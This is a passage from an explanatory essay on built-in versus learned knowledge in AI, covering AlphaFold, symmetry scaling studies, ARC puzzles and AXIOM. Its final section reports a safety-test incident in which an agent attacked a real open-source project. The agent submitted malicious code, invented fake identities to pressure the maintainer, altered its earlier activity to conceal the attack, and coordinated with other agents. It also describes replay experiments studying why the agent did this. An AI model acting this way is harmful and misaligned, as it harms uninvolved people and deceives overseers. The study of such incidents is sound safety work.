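The strictest piece of built-in knowledge concerned rotation. Turning a molecule round changes the coordinates of its atoms but nothing about the molecule itself. Let f be the network, x its input, and g·x the same input after a rotation g. Then

invariance: f(g·x) = f(x)
equivariance: f(g·x) = g·f(x)

An invariant output stays the same when the input rotates, and an equivariant output rotates with it. Suppose one atom sits at (0, 0) and another at (3, 4), five units away, and the second pulls on the first with a force of (6, 8). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the second atom to (−4, 3). The distance is still five, so the energy of the pair doesn't change, which makes it invariant. The force makes the same quarter turn and becomes (−8, 6), which makes it equivariant. A network without built-in symmetry could get the first arrangement right and the second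 one wrong.

In the last stage of AlphaFold 2, each amino acid has a position and an orientation. The network uses attention, an operation in which each element of the input gathers information from the others and gives more weight to the relevant ones. The weights depend partly on distances between points fixed to the amino acids. Those distances stay the same when the whole molecule turns, so the weights do too. The network then moves each amino acid relative to its own orientation, so turning the whole molecule before this step turns the predicted structure in the same way. The design guarantees this without testing, whatever parameter values training produces.

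Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in physics and geometry with producing a network that "learns far more efficiently from the limited data". When they removed components, they found that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. But the symmetric last stage seems to have mattered less than its elegance suggests, because DeepMind found that removing most of its complexity made only a modest difference.

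### What AlphaFold 3 dropped, and what went wrong

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2 used orientations and angles specific to amino acids, which would have been complicated to extend to arbitrary chemistry. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe removing these features, along with all the equivariant processing and the penalties for impossible chemistry that DeepMind had needed to tune carefully. They also cut the processing of evolutionary alignments to four simple blocks. This fits Sutton's complaint about the complexity of built-in knowledge.

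The new last stage is a diffusion model. During training, the developers added random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learned to recover them. Recovering them from a little noise required getting the details of neighbouring atoms right, while heavy noise required working out the overall shape. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The developers also rotated and shifted the training structures at random, so the network could learn from examples that orientation makes no difference.

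AlphaFold 3 kept the triangle operations. Like AlphaFold 2, it has 48 blocks that revise the table of pairs, and they handle pairs in largely the same way. DeepMind removed the rule that it could replace with rotated training examples, but kept the part that helps the network work out distances.

AlphaFold 3 was significantly more accurate than its predecessor on single proteins and on complexes of several proteins. On *PoseBusters*, a standard test of placing small molecules on proteins, a prediction passes if it is within 2 ångströms of the experimental position. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 passed 80.5% of the time, and 93.2% when told which pocket of the protein to use. The previous best without the pocket was 38%, according to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters,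 Mahmoud and Lill, 2025). On RNA, however, AlphaFold 3 did not match the best entry that had help from human experts.

The new design also made some basic errors. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed mirror-image forms, which can have very different effects in the body. AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on *PoseBusters*, even though its input included reference structures with the correct handedness and the developers penalised such mistakes when choosing among its predictions. It also sometimes placed atoms on top of each other, and in extreme cases whole chains overlapped. Equivariance to rotation would not have prevented either error, because rotating a structure changes neither its handedness nor whether its atoms overlap.

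Diffusion also tended to make AlphaFold 3 invent plausible, compact structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data. The earlier program drew these stretches as long, loose ribbons, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same, which greatly reduced the inventions. So some of the old architecture's behaviour came back through the data, much as Pomerleau put his knowledge of roadsides into the training images instead of the network.

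### SimpleFold and its borrowed examples

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, went much further. It is a protein-folding program built from general-purpose transformer blocks, of the kind used in image generators. It doesn't use evolutionary alignments, a table of pairs, triangles or equivariant parts. Like AlphaFold 3, it learned about rotation from randomly rotated examples. The table gives average scores on two sets of proteins, of which CASP14 is the harder. A score of 1 means a perfect match to the experimental structure.

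| Program | Alignments | Triangles | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | no | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | no | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The largest SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier set but only 85% on CASP14. ESMFold is a better comparison for judging the effect of the triangles, since it also uses no alignments, and SimpleFold slightly beats it on CASP14. The gap to AlphaFold 2 may therefore come more from the missing alignments than from the missing geometry. SimpleFold's CASP14 scores also rose steadily with network size, as Sutton would expect.

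SimpleFold relied heavily on earlier models, though. It receives each sequence through ESM2, a large language model that other researchers had trained on protein sequences. The biggest version learned from more than 8 million structures predicted by earlier folding programs, compared with about 160,000 from experiments. Those programs had the geometry that SimpleFold leaves out. Stockfish's developers did something similar when they trained their small network on Leela's scores. SimpleFold is good evidence that a plain network can learn what specialised ones have already learned, but it doesn't show that a plain network could reach the same accuracy from the experimental structures alone.

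Moradzadeh and colleagues, at the chip maker NVIDIA and the University of Washington, wrote in November 2026 that triangle operations remain at the core of AlphaFold 3 and most later folding programs. Much recent work tries to reduce the computation these operations need. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) presents Pairmixer, which keeps the multiplication described above and drops the attention that AlphaFold runs alongside it. Moradzadeh and colleagues' operator, TriHyena, still combines information through a third amino acid but does not use the entry for the triangle's third side. In training, it runs on average 2.8 times as fast as an optimised version of triangle attention. They note that a rival program that approximated the triangle operations lost some accuracy where molecules meet.

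### Does the advantage survive more computation?

If Sutton's lesson is right, the benefit of built-in symmetry should fade as computing power grows. This is hard to test on proteins because the programs differ in so many ways, so researchers have tested it on simpler physical problems.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two transformers to predict how rigid objects move and collide: an ordinary one and one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Across training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one. Their fitted curve implies that the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The advantage did not clearly grow or shrink over that range.

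When training data were scarce, the equivariant network had a much larger lead. But the ordinary network caught up when Brehmer and colleagues randomly transformed its training examples and trained it on them thousands of times. Building a symmetry into the architecture can therefore replace a lot of repeated training, which helps most when examples are few and computing time is expensive.

Both networks in the comparison had some prior knowledge built in. Each had a rule that every object moves as a rigid whole, because this improved the results substantially. Brehmer and colleagues measured compute by counting idealised operations, but two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Their largest compute budget was about a millionth of that used for the largest language models of the time.

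Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, report a result that goes more strongly against Sutton. They trained networks to predict energies and forces in molecules, with 34 million training examples. In each case, error fell with computation C roughly as

error ∝ C^(−γ)

A larger exponent γ means extra computation helps more. γ was 0.14 for a network with no built-in rotational symmetry and 0.40 for the one with the most detailed geometric features. With ten times the computation, the first network's error falls by about 28% and the second's by about 60%, so the gap widens as both networks grow. Neither adding rotated copies of the examples nor penalizing the first network for breaking the symmetry improved its γ.

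These networks differ in more than symmetry, so symmetry may not explain the whole gap. But it is a plausible cause, because the exponent also rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh changed only the level of geometric detail within one design. A bigger doubt is whether their unconstrained network was a fair comparison, since they left out ordinary transformers, whose training became unstable at larger sizes, and used a simpler kind of network instead.

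*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) makes the opposite case with PET, a transformer-based network that learns rotational symmetry from data. For one property used to study crystals by magnetic resonance, a single large PET model matches or improves on a group of eight specialised models. It also fits two to fourteen times as many atoms on a graphics chip as equivariant networks. PET gets closer to exact symmetry as the model grows.

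The evidence does not settle whether built-in symmetry or unconstrained training will prove better. Built-in symmetry clearly reduces the data needed, and in both scaling studies it also reduced computation as the researchers counted it. A well-designed unconstrained network may still be the better choice if it runs faster on existing chips. Even then, its symmetry is approximate and someone has to measure the error, whereas an equivariant network is symmetric by design.

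### Altering the binding site

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's shape together with the position of the molecule bound to it, called the ligand. Drug developers need these models to work for molecules and proteins that nobody has studied. Masters and colleagues tested whether four co-folding models had learned why a ligand binds or only where ligands usually go.

The researchers began with CDK2, an enzyme that holds the energy-carrying molecule ATP in a pocket. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it there. The researchers changed all eleven amino acids whose side chains touched ATP. In one version they replaced them with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removing most of the attraction. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. In the third they used amino acids very different in size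 and polarity from the originals.

With glycine, all four models left ATP in the same position. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP entirely inside the pocket, while AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted it somewhat but were still biased toward the original site. Several predictions had overlapping atoms. The dissimilar amino acids did not move ATP out of the site either.

Masters and colleagues then ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound. The estimates were 61% for the natural enzyme, 42% with glycine, and zero for the other two versions. The glycine result is therefore a much less serious failure than it looks, since ATP could plausibly remain in the emptied pocket, but the other two results are hard to defend.

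The models might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data, but three of the four behaved the same way with MEK1, a protein complex that was not. The researchers also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard collection. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, it put the ligand in its original position 78% of the time for natural proteins and 42% to 52% of the time after the alterations. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores are usually a good guide to its accuracy, but here they were little help in identifying errors.

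Changes to the ligand had mixed effects. Masters and colleagues attached small chemical groups to a sugar until it could no longer bind. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first group was added, although in the simulation it was still bound 81% of the time. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. They also replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule part of the way out, and the other two models hardly moved it. The models seem to have learned some physics, but not enough to override a familiar pattern.

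Part of the explanation may be the built-in knowledge itself. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few amino acids probably doesn't change the results of the search for related proteins. The evolutionary evidence, which most of the models rely on heavily, then still describes a family of proteins that bind ATP. That evidence is a poor guide to a protein that a researcher has deliberately broken, even though it is an excellent guide to proteins that evolved.

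These alterations were extreme, and a drug developer would seldom replace a whole pocket, but the weakness also appears in ordinary use. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, a 2026 benchmark, found that the accuracy of current models depends strongly on how closely a case resembles their training data. Masters and colleagues recommend building more physics into future models, including the repulsion between atoms that are too close. That would deal with overlapping atoms. It is less certain that it would also help a model predict when a drug fails to bind, and they did not build such a model to find out. In the meantime, they advise checking important predictions with simulations or experiments.

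### Reading the reasons for a fold

AlphaFold 2's designers could explain why its table of pairs exists and why its last stage ignores rotation, but not, from the design alone, why the program folded a given protein as it did. In AlphaFold 3, each entry in the table is a list of 128 numbers, and training determines what they mean.

Jumper and colleagues had to study the trained network to learn more. They froze it and trained a separate read-out for each of its 48 blocks to convert the network's internal state at that block into a structure. Each protein passes through the blocks four times, so this gave 192 snapshots of one prediction. For one bacterial protein, the network settled on the final shape within a few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the parts almost to the end. The snapshots show when the network reached a shape,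 but not what evidence led to it.

*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) alters the internal states of three protein-folding architectures to trace how they turn biochemical information into geometry. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) examines one folding model, ESMFold, using sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. A language model helped name the features. In ESMFold's table of amino-acid pairs, 91% of what the researchers identified was geometric, while information about the sequence stayed mostly in a separate part of the network.

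The built-in table probably made this easier by giving the network an obvious place to store geometric information. Even so, the researchers needed a second round of training and much interpretation to find out what the table contained. They mapped how the features influence one another, and known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. The rest could be mistakes in the map, faults in ESMFold, or real biochemistry that nobody has described yet.

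## ARC puzzles and simple games: building in an infant's core knowledge

AlphaFold's designers knew which facts of geometry their program would need. Choosing what to build into a general AI is harder, because nobody can list its tasks in advance. Some cognitive scientists suggest starting where babies seem to start, with a few broad ideas, such as that the world contains solid objects and that some things have goals. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to assume these ideas and little else, and a game-playing program called AXIOM has some of them built in.

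### What infants seem to start with

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls these ideas core knowledge. In a 2007 review of that name, she and Katherine Kinzler describe separate mental systems for objects, agents, number and space. Each system is quite limited. The object system, for example, treats an object as something that moves as a connected whole, follows an unbroken path and affects other objects only by touching them.

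Infants can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at things, assuming that surprising events hold their attention. Philip Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle. When the block was gone, the infants looked longer at two short rods than at one long rod, as if they expected the visible ends to belong together. Karen Wynn (1992) put one doll behind a screen and then another while five-month-olds watched. The infants looked longer when the screen came down to show one doll than when it showed two.

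A long look can have other explanations, and a four-month-old has had four months of practice at seeing. Newborns react to the rod test in the opposite way, which suggests that at least this expectation develops after birth. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues, argues that for AI design it may not matter much whether children are born with an idea or learn it very early. Either way, the paper argues, children have basic physics and psychology in place before they face most new tasks, and machines should too.

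The main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between ice floes. A deep reinforcement-learning network trained on about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as a professional human tester who had practised for about two hours. Later networks nearly matched the human score, but they also needed about 924 hours.

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks that ordinary networks lack something more abstract, namely variables, which are placeholders that can stand for any value. In the 1990s he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, it copied every digit except the last, which it still made 0. The training examples fitted both "copy every digit" and "copy the rest and finish with 0", and people naturally choose the first rule. Marcus thought the network had to learn about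 each digit separately because it had no variables.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus proposes building in variables, objects, sets, places, causality and several other concepts. He points out that AlphaZero's designers built in its tree search. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a trained network with explicit symbols and rules.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

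Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "the efficiency with which a learning system turns experience and priors into skill" at tasks it has not met before. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain almost any skill by supplying enough rules or practice. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million games to become superb at chess.

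Leaving out some weights and an average over different ways of training, Chollet's formula is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the learner has practised. Priors are the part of the solution the learner started with, and experience is the relevant information it received afterwards. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, and their priors and experience add up to 0.3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Dividing the difficulty by these totals gives 2 and 0.5, so the first learner is rated four times as intelligent on that task.

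Built-in knowledge therefore counts against a system unless it helps with much more than it directly contains. Comparisons are fair only between systems with similar built-in knowledge. Chollet chose core knowledge as the common starting point because people already have it. He defined the formula's quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can compute those lengths in general, so his puzzles are a practical substitute for the formula.

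The definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the approach may be so closely tied to one class of puzzle that it measures aptitude for those puzzles.

### A puzzle with a single row

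The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later called ARC-AGI, for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it exactly to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas such as object persistence, goals, counting, symmetry and connectedness.

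Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, but a made-up puzzle with one row is enough to show the idea. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 0 3 3 3 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 3 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 5 5 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 5 5 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 4 4 4 0 0 6 0 | ? |

In example 1, someone looking at the colours sees a red dot and a green bar, and the dot disappears. In example 2, they see a grey bar and a blue dot, and the dot disappears again. The bar is on the right in one example and on the left in the other, so position can't be the rule. The natural conclusion is that the larger object stays, which gives 0 4 4 4 0 0 0 0. To reach this conclusion, the solver has to treat neighbouring cells of the same colour as a single object and compare sizes.

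A rule that keeps the colour with the highest number also fits both examples, and it gives 0 0 0 0 0 0 6 0. A person would be unlikely to think of this rule, because people see colours where a program usually receives digits. To look for such differences, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state their rules as well as produce the grids in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). On simple ARC-style puzzles, OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate as people, but it more often relied on a rule the designers had not intended, sometimes one about the colours' numbers. The grid alone does not show which rule a solver used, just as ALVINN's score did not show whether it steered by the road or the grass.

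### From hand-written search to o3

Johan Wind won the first ARC contest in 2020 with a program that used hand-written grid operations, such as cropping a picture or separating it into objects. The program tried short sequences of these operations until one reproduced the examples, and it solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. But the number of possible sequences grows very fast with length. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four and ten billion of five.

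A language model can guide the search by suggesting plausible programs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had one write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, and Jeremy Berman later used one to improve programs over several generations. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reproduces their scores of 43% and 53.6%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained by reward to reason at length before answering, did better without any components designed for grids. It scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored about 5% earlier that year. OpenAI had included some of ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training data, so the format was familiar, but the test puzzles were new.

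ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Reasoning models of the time scored in the low single digits. In early December, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model up to then, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. The foundation also noticed that one model's reasoning used ARC's usual matching of digits to colours, which the prompt had not mentioned, so ARC material was evidently well represented in that model's training data.

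### Tiny networks and a program with no network

Some researchers instead built very small systems. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has only about 7 million weights, and ARC Prize chose the paper describing it as the best of the 2025 contest. The model keeps a draft answer and a block of working numbers, updates the working numbers several times, revises the draft, and repeats the cycle. It solved about 45% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2.

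The network has no built-in concept of an object, but its training still contains human knowledge. Jolicoeur-Martineau created up to a thousand variants of each puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. The network can learn from these variants that colours are interchangeable and that most rules still work when the grid is rotated. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on rotated examples in much the same way.

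*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that reached about that score after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late 2026 a 76-million-weight model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

The clearest recent test of hand-built core knowledge is AlexNot, which has no neural network. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns. People can read all of its reasoning. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, close to the score of the third-placed entry in the 2025 contest. This comparison somewhat overstates AlexNot's performance, because its developers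 could study the public puzzles, while the contest used hidden ones.

| System | Method | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | language model writes many programs | ARC-AGI-1 | 43% | $400 |
| Berman, 2024 | language model improves programs in rounds | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | $29 |
| o3, 2024 | language model reasons at length | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $20 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | small network revises a draft | ARC-AGI-2 (public) | 7.8% | $2.10 |
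| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | neural network | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | language model reasons at length | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| AlexNot, 2026 | hand-built search, no network | ARC-AGI-2 (public) | 13.3% | $0.000035 |

AlexNot uses very few resources. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests the two systems solve partly different sets of puzzles. Case and Danger do not recommend returning to purely symbolic AI.

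### Who leads in late 2026

General-purpose language models hold the top places on all three versions of ARC. On ARC Prize's official list, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 close behind. All three developers used black-box training and did not need to write an object detector to get these scores.

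The best systems that run offline have nearly caught up on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's Grand Prize with 91.25% on hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that system, an open language model writes and tests programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects and revises the answers. Frieder had four modest graphics chips for twelve hours to solve 240 puzzles, or about twelve minutes of one chip's time per puzzle.

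ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces still pictures with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. That month, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made a case for built-in compositional structure, linked it to Marcus's, and presented large neural models' persistent difficulty with ARC as what that case would predict. But ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) recorded 30.2% on the new games in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, so within about six months the new games no longer supported that argument.

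Solving the games is still expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. Some runs on the 25 public games have cost less, but developers can study those games beforehand. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho that completed all 25 for $2,986, or about $119 a game.

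### Visible notes and hidden reasoning

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% depends on how much it can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes, which anyone can read, and its best score is 62.7%. The 99.9% comes from a setup where it also keeps its internal reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see, and the system condenses long histories. Faisal reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which falls from 100% to 70.3% in the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%.

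OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings open to every customer are fair, but software made for the benchmark is not. Letting a model keep its reasoning seems reasonable for comparing ability, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But it is a loss for oversight, because the version that plays best is also the one whose reasoning is hardest for outsiders to check.

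The visible notes are surprisingly symbolic. Astra wrote down objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs identify coloured mechanisms. When it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. Tycho similarly builds an executable model of a game and tries to prove it wrong before using it to plan.

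These scores measure ability and don't directly measure safety. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, lists "alignment" among the capabilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, but the score depends only on which levels a system completes and how many actions it takes. An agent that would deceive its users could score 100%. ARC Prize also reports that it saw no sign of Astra trying to break out of the closed environment in which it ran code. That is useful to know, but it doesn't affect the score.

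### AXIOM's objects and rules

*AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at the company VERSES, applies the idea of core knowledge more literally. The program learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without a neural network or gradient descent. It has four parts, all of them mixture models, which explain data as coming from one of several sources. These models add a source when the existing ones fit badly.

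The slot model groups pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and size. The identity model sorts these objects into types, so that whatever the program learns about one red ball applies to the next. The transition model contains a stock of simple motions, each with the form

next state = D × current state + b

where the state includes the object's position and velocity, and D and b are fixed for that motion. A ball at height 50 that falls three units per step will be at 47 next. The interaction model predicts when an object will switch to another motion, and whether a reward or penalty will follow, from the object's type, what is near it and what the player does. After a few bounces, for instance, it can predict that a ball touching a paddle will start to move upwards.

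AXIOM regularly merges redundant sources, which lets it form a general rule from a few similar events. To choose an action, it simulates several possible futures and favours those likely to bring reward or new information about the rules.

The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games, with only 10,000 steps of play in each. One of its rivals, DreamerV3, also learns a world model, a representation of its environment that it uses to predict the results of actions. DreamerV3's world model is a neural network that starts with no concept of an object. AXIOM learned from fewer steps than both DreamerV3 and a second rival that has no world model, and it had at most about a tenth as many parameters as standard models.

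People can also read much of what AXIOM has learned. They can list its objects, types and motions, and plot where on the screen it predicts a reward or penalty. This helped when the researchers changed objects' colours halfway through a game, and AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Because the cause was clear from the design, they could largely fix the problem by having AXIOM identify objects by shape alone. Pomerleau needed a road test and a study of hidden weights to make a comparable diagnosis.

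However, the games suit AXIOM extremely well. Its developers designed them, and each has a few plainly coloured shapes moving in simple ways on an empty background, which is almost exactly the kind of world AXIOM is built to model. The limit of 10,000 steps also favours whichever system starts with the most built-in knowledge. DreamerV3 can handle far richer worlds. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it found diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. AXIOM's developers acknowledge that they engineered its core concepts by hand, and it is unclear how the program would find objects in an ordinary photograph, where one object has many colours and shadows.

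### Built in, learned or both

The ARC results mostly support learning concepts rather than building them in. With hand-built core knowledge, AlexNot got a respectable score for almost no money, but that score is more than 80 percentage points below the leaders'. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026) concluded from the success of hybrid systems that high performance requires compositional representations. That may still be true, but the leading models seem to have acquired such representations in training, without a designer building them in.

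Marcus interprets the same progress differently, arguing in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that models which write and run code are already hybrids, since the code is symbolic. Astra's maze solver fits this description because it is an explicit program that manipulates variables, and Frieder's system also gets its answers from programs. But this supports only half of his position, because symbols proved useful as tools while the concepts he wanted designers to build in, such as objects and causes, came from training.

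It is less clear whether the scores measure intelligence in Chollet's sense. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, so within a game it learns from less experience than people do. But Chollet's formula also counts everything a system brings to the game. Astra was trained on an enormous amount of human text, while people have a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution gave them. Nobody has measured either total, so the claim that Astra learns more efficiently than people holds only if we count experience from the first move of each game.

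*Continual-ARC* (2026) also points out that ARC tests learning only once, within a single episode, so it can't distinguish a memorised answer from a more abstract skill. It proposes a long stream of freshly generated puzzles to show whether a system gets better with practice. AXIOM would be interesting to test on these because anyone could see which rules it had kept from one puzzle to the next, but it would first need a way to represent rules about whole pictures as well as moving objects.

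## A general-purpose agent that attacked a real software project in a safety test

An agent in an ARC game can't harm anyone outside the game. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed how some agents treat people unconnected to their task. One of them, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project while trying to solve a security exercise. People who think black-box training is unsafe can obviously cite the episode as evidence. How much it proves depends on why the model behaved as it did and whether a system built differently would have done better.

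### What happened in July

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the exercise, in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, working alone over many steps. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do.

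In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the problem affected nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can propose a change and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Although nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, Mythos 5 created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it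 had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

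Some circumstances partly excuse the agent's behavior. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led it to conclude that it could only solve the exercise by going beyond the intended task. AISI also had not told it to leave outsiders alone. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. AISI stresses that the test conditions do not reflect commercial use. The difference may be smaller than usual for Mythos 5 because, according to iTnews, Anthropic supplies it to invited customers for defensive security work without the safety filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

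### Replays with corrected notes

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the model was simply mistaken about this, accurate information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the episode with a simulator in place of the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

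When the record of an agent's work gets too long, the model routinely writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers stopped the episode just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They edited its summary to remove misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the agent continue from each version for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

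After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 corrections in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25, so an explicit ban usually worked where information about who would be hurt had not. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that developers would normally put such a ban in the main instructions, where it might have more effect.

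Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

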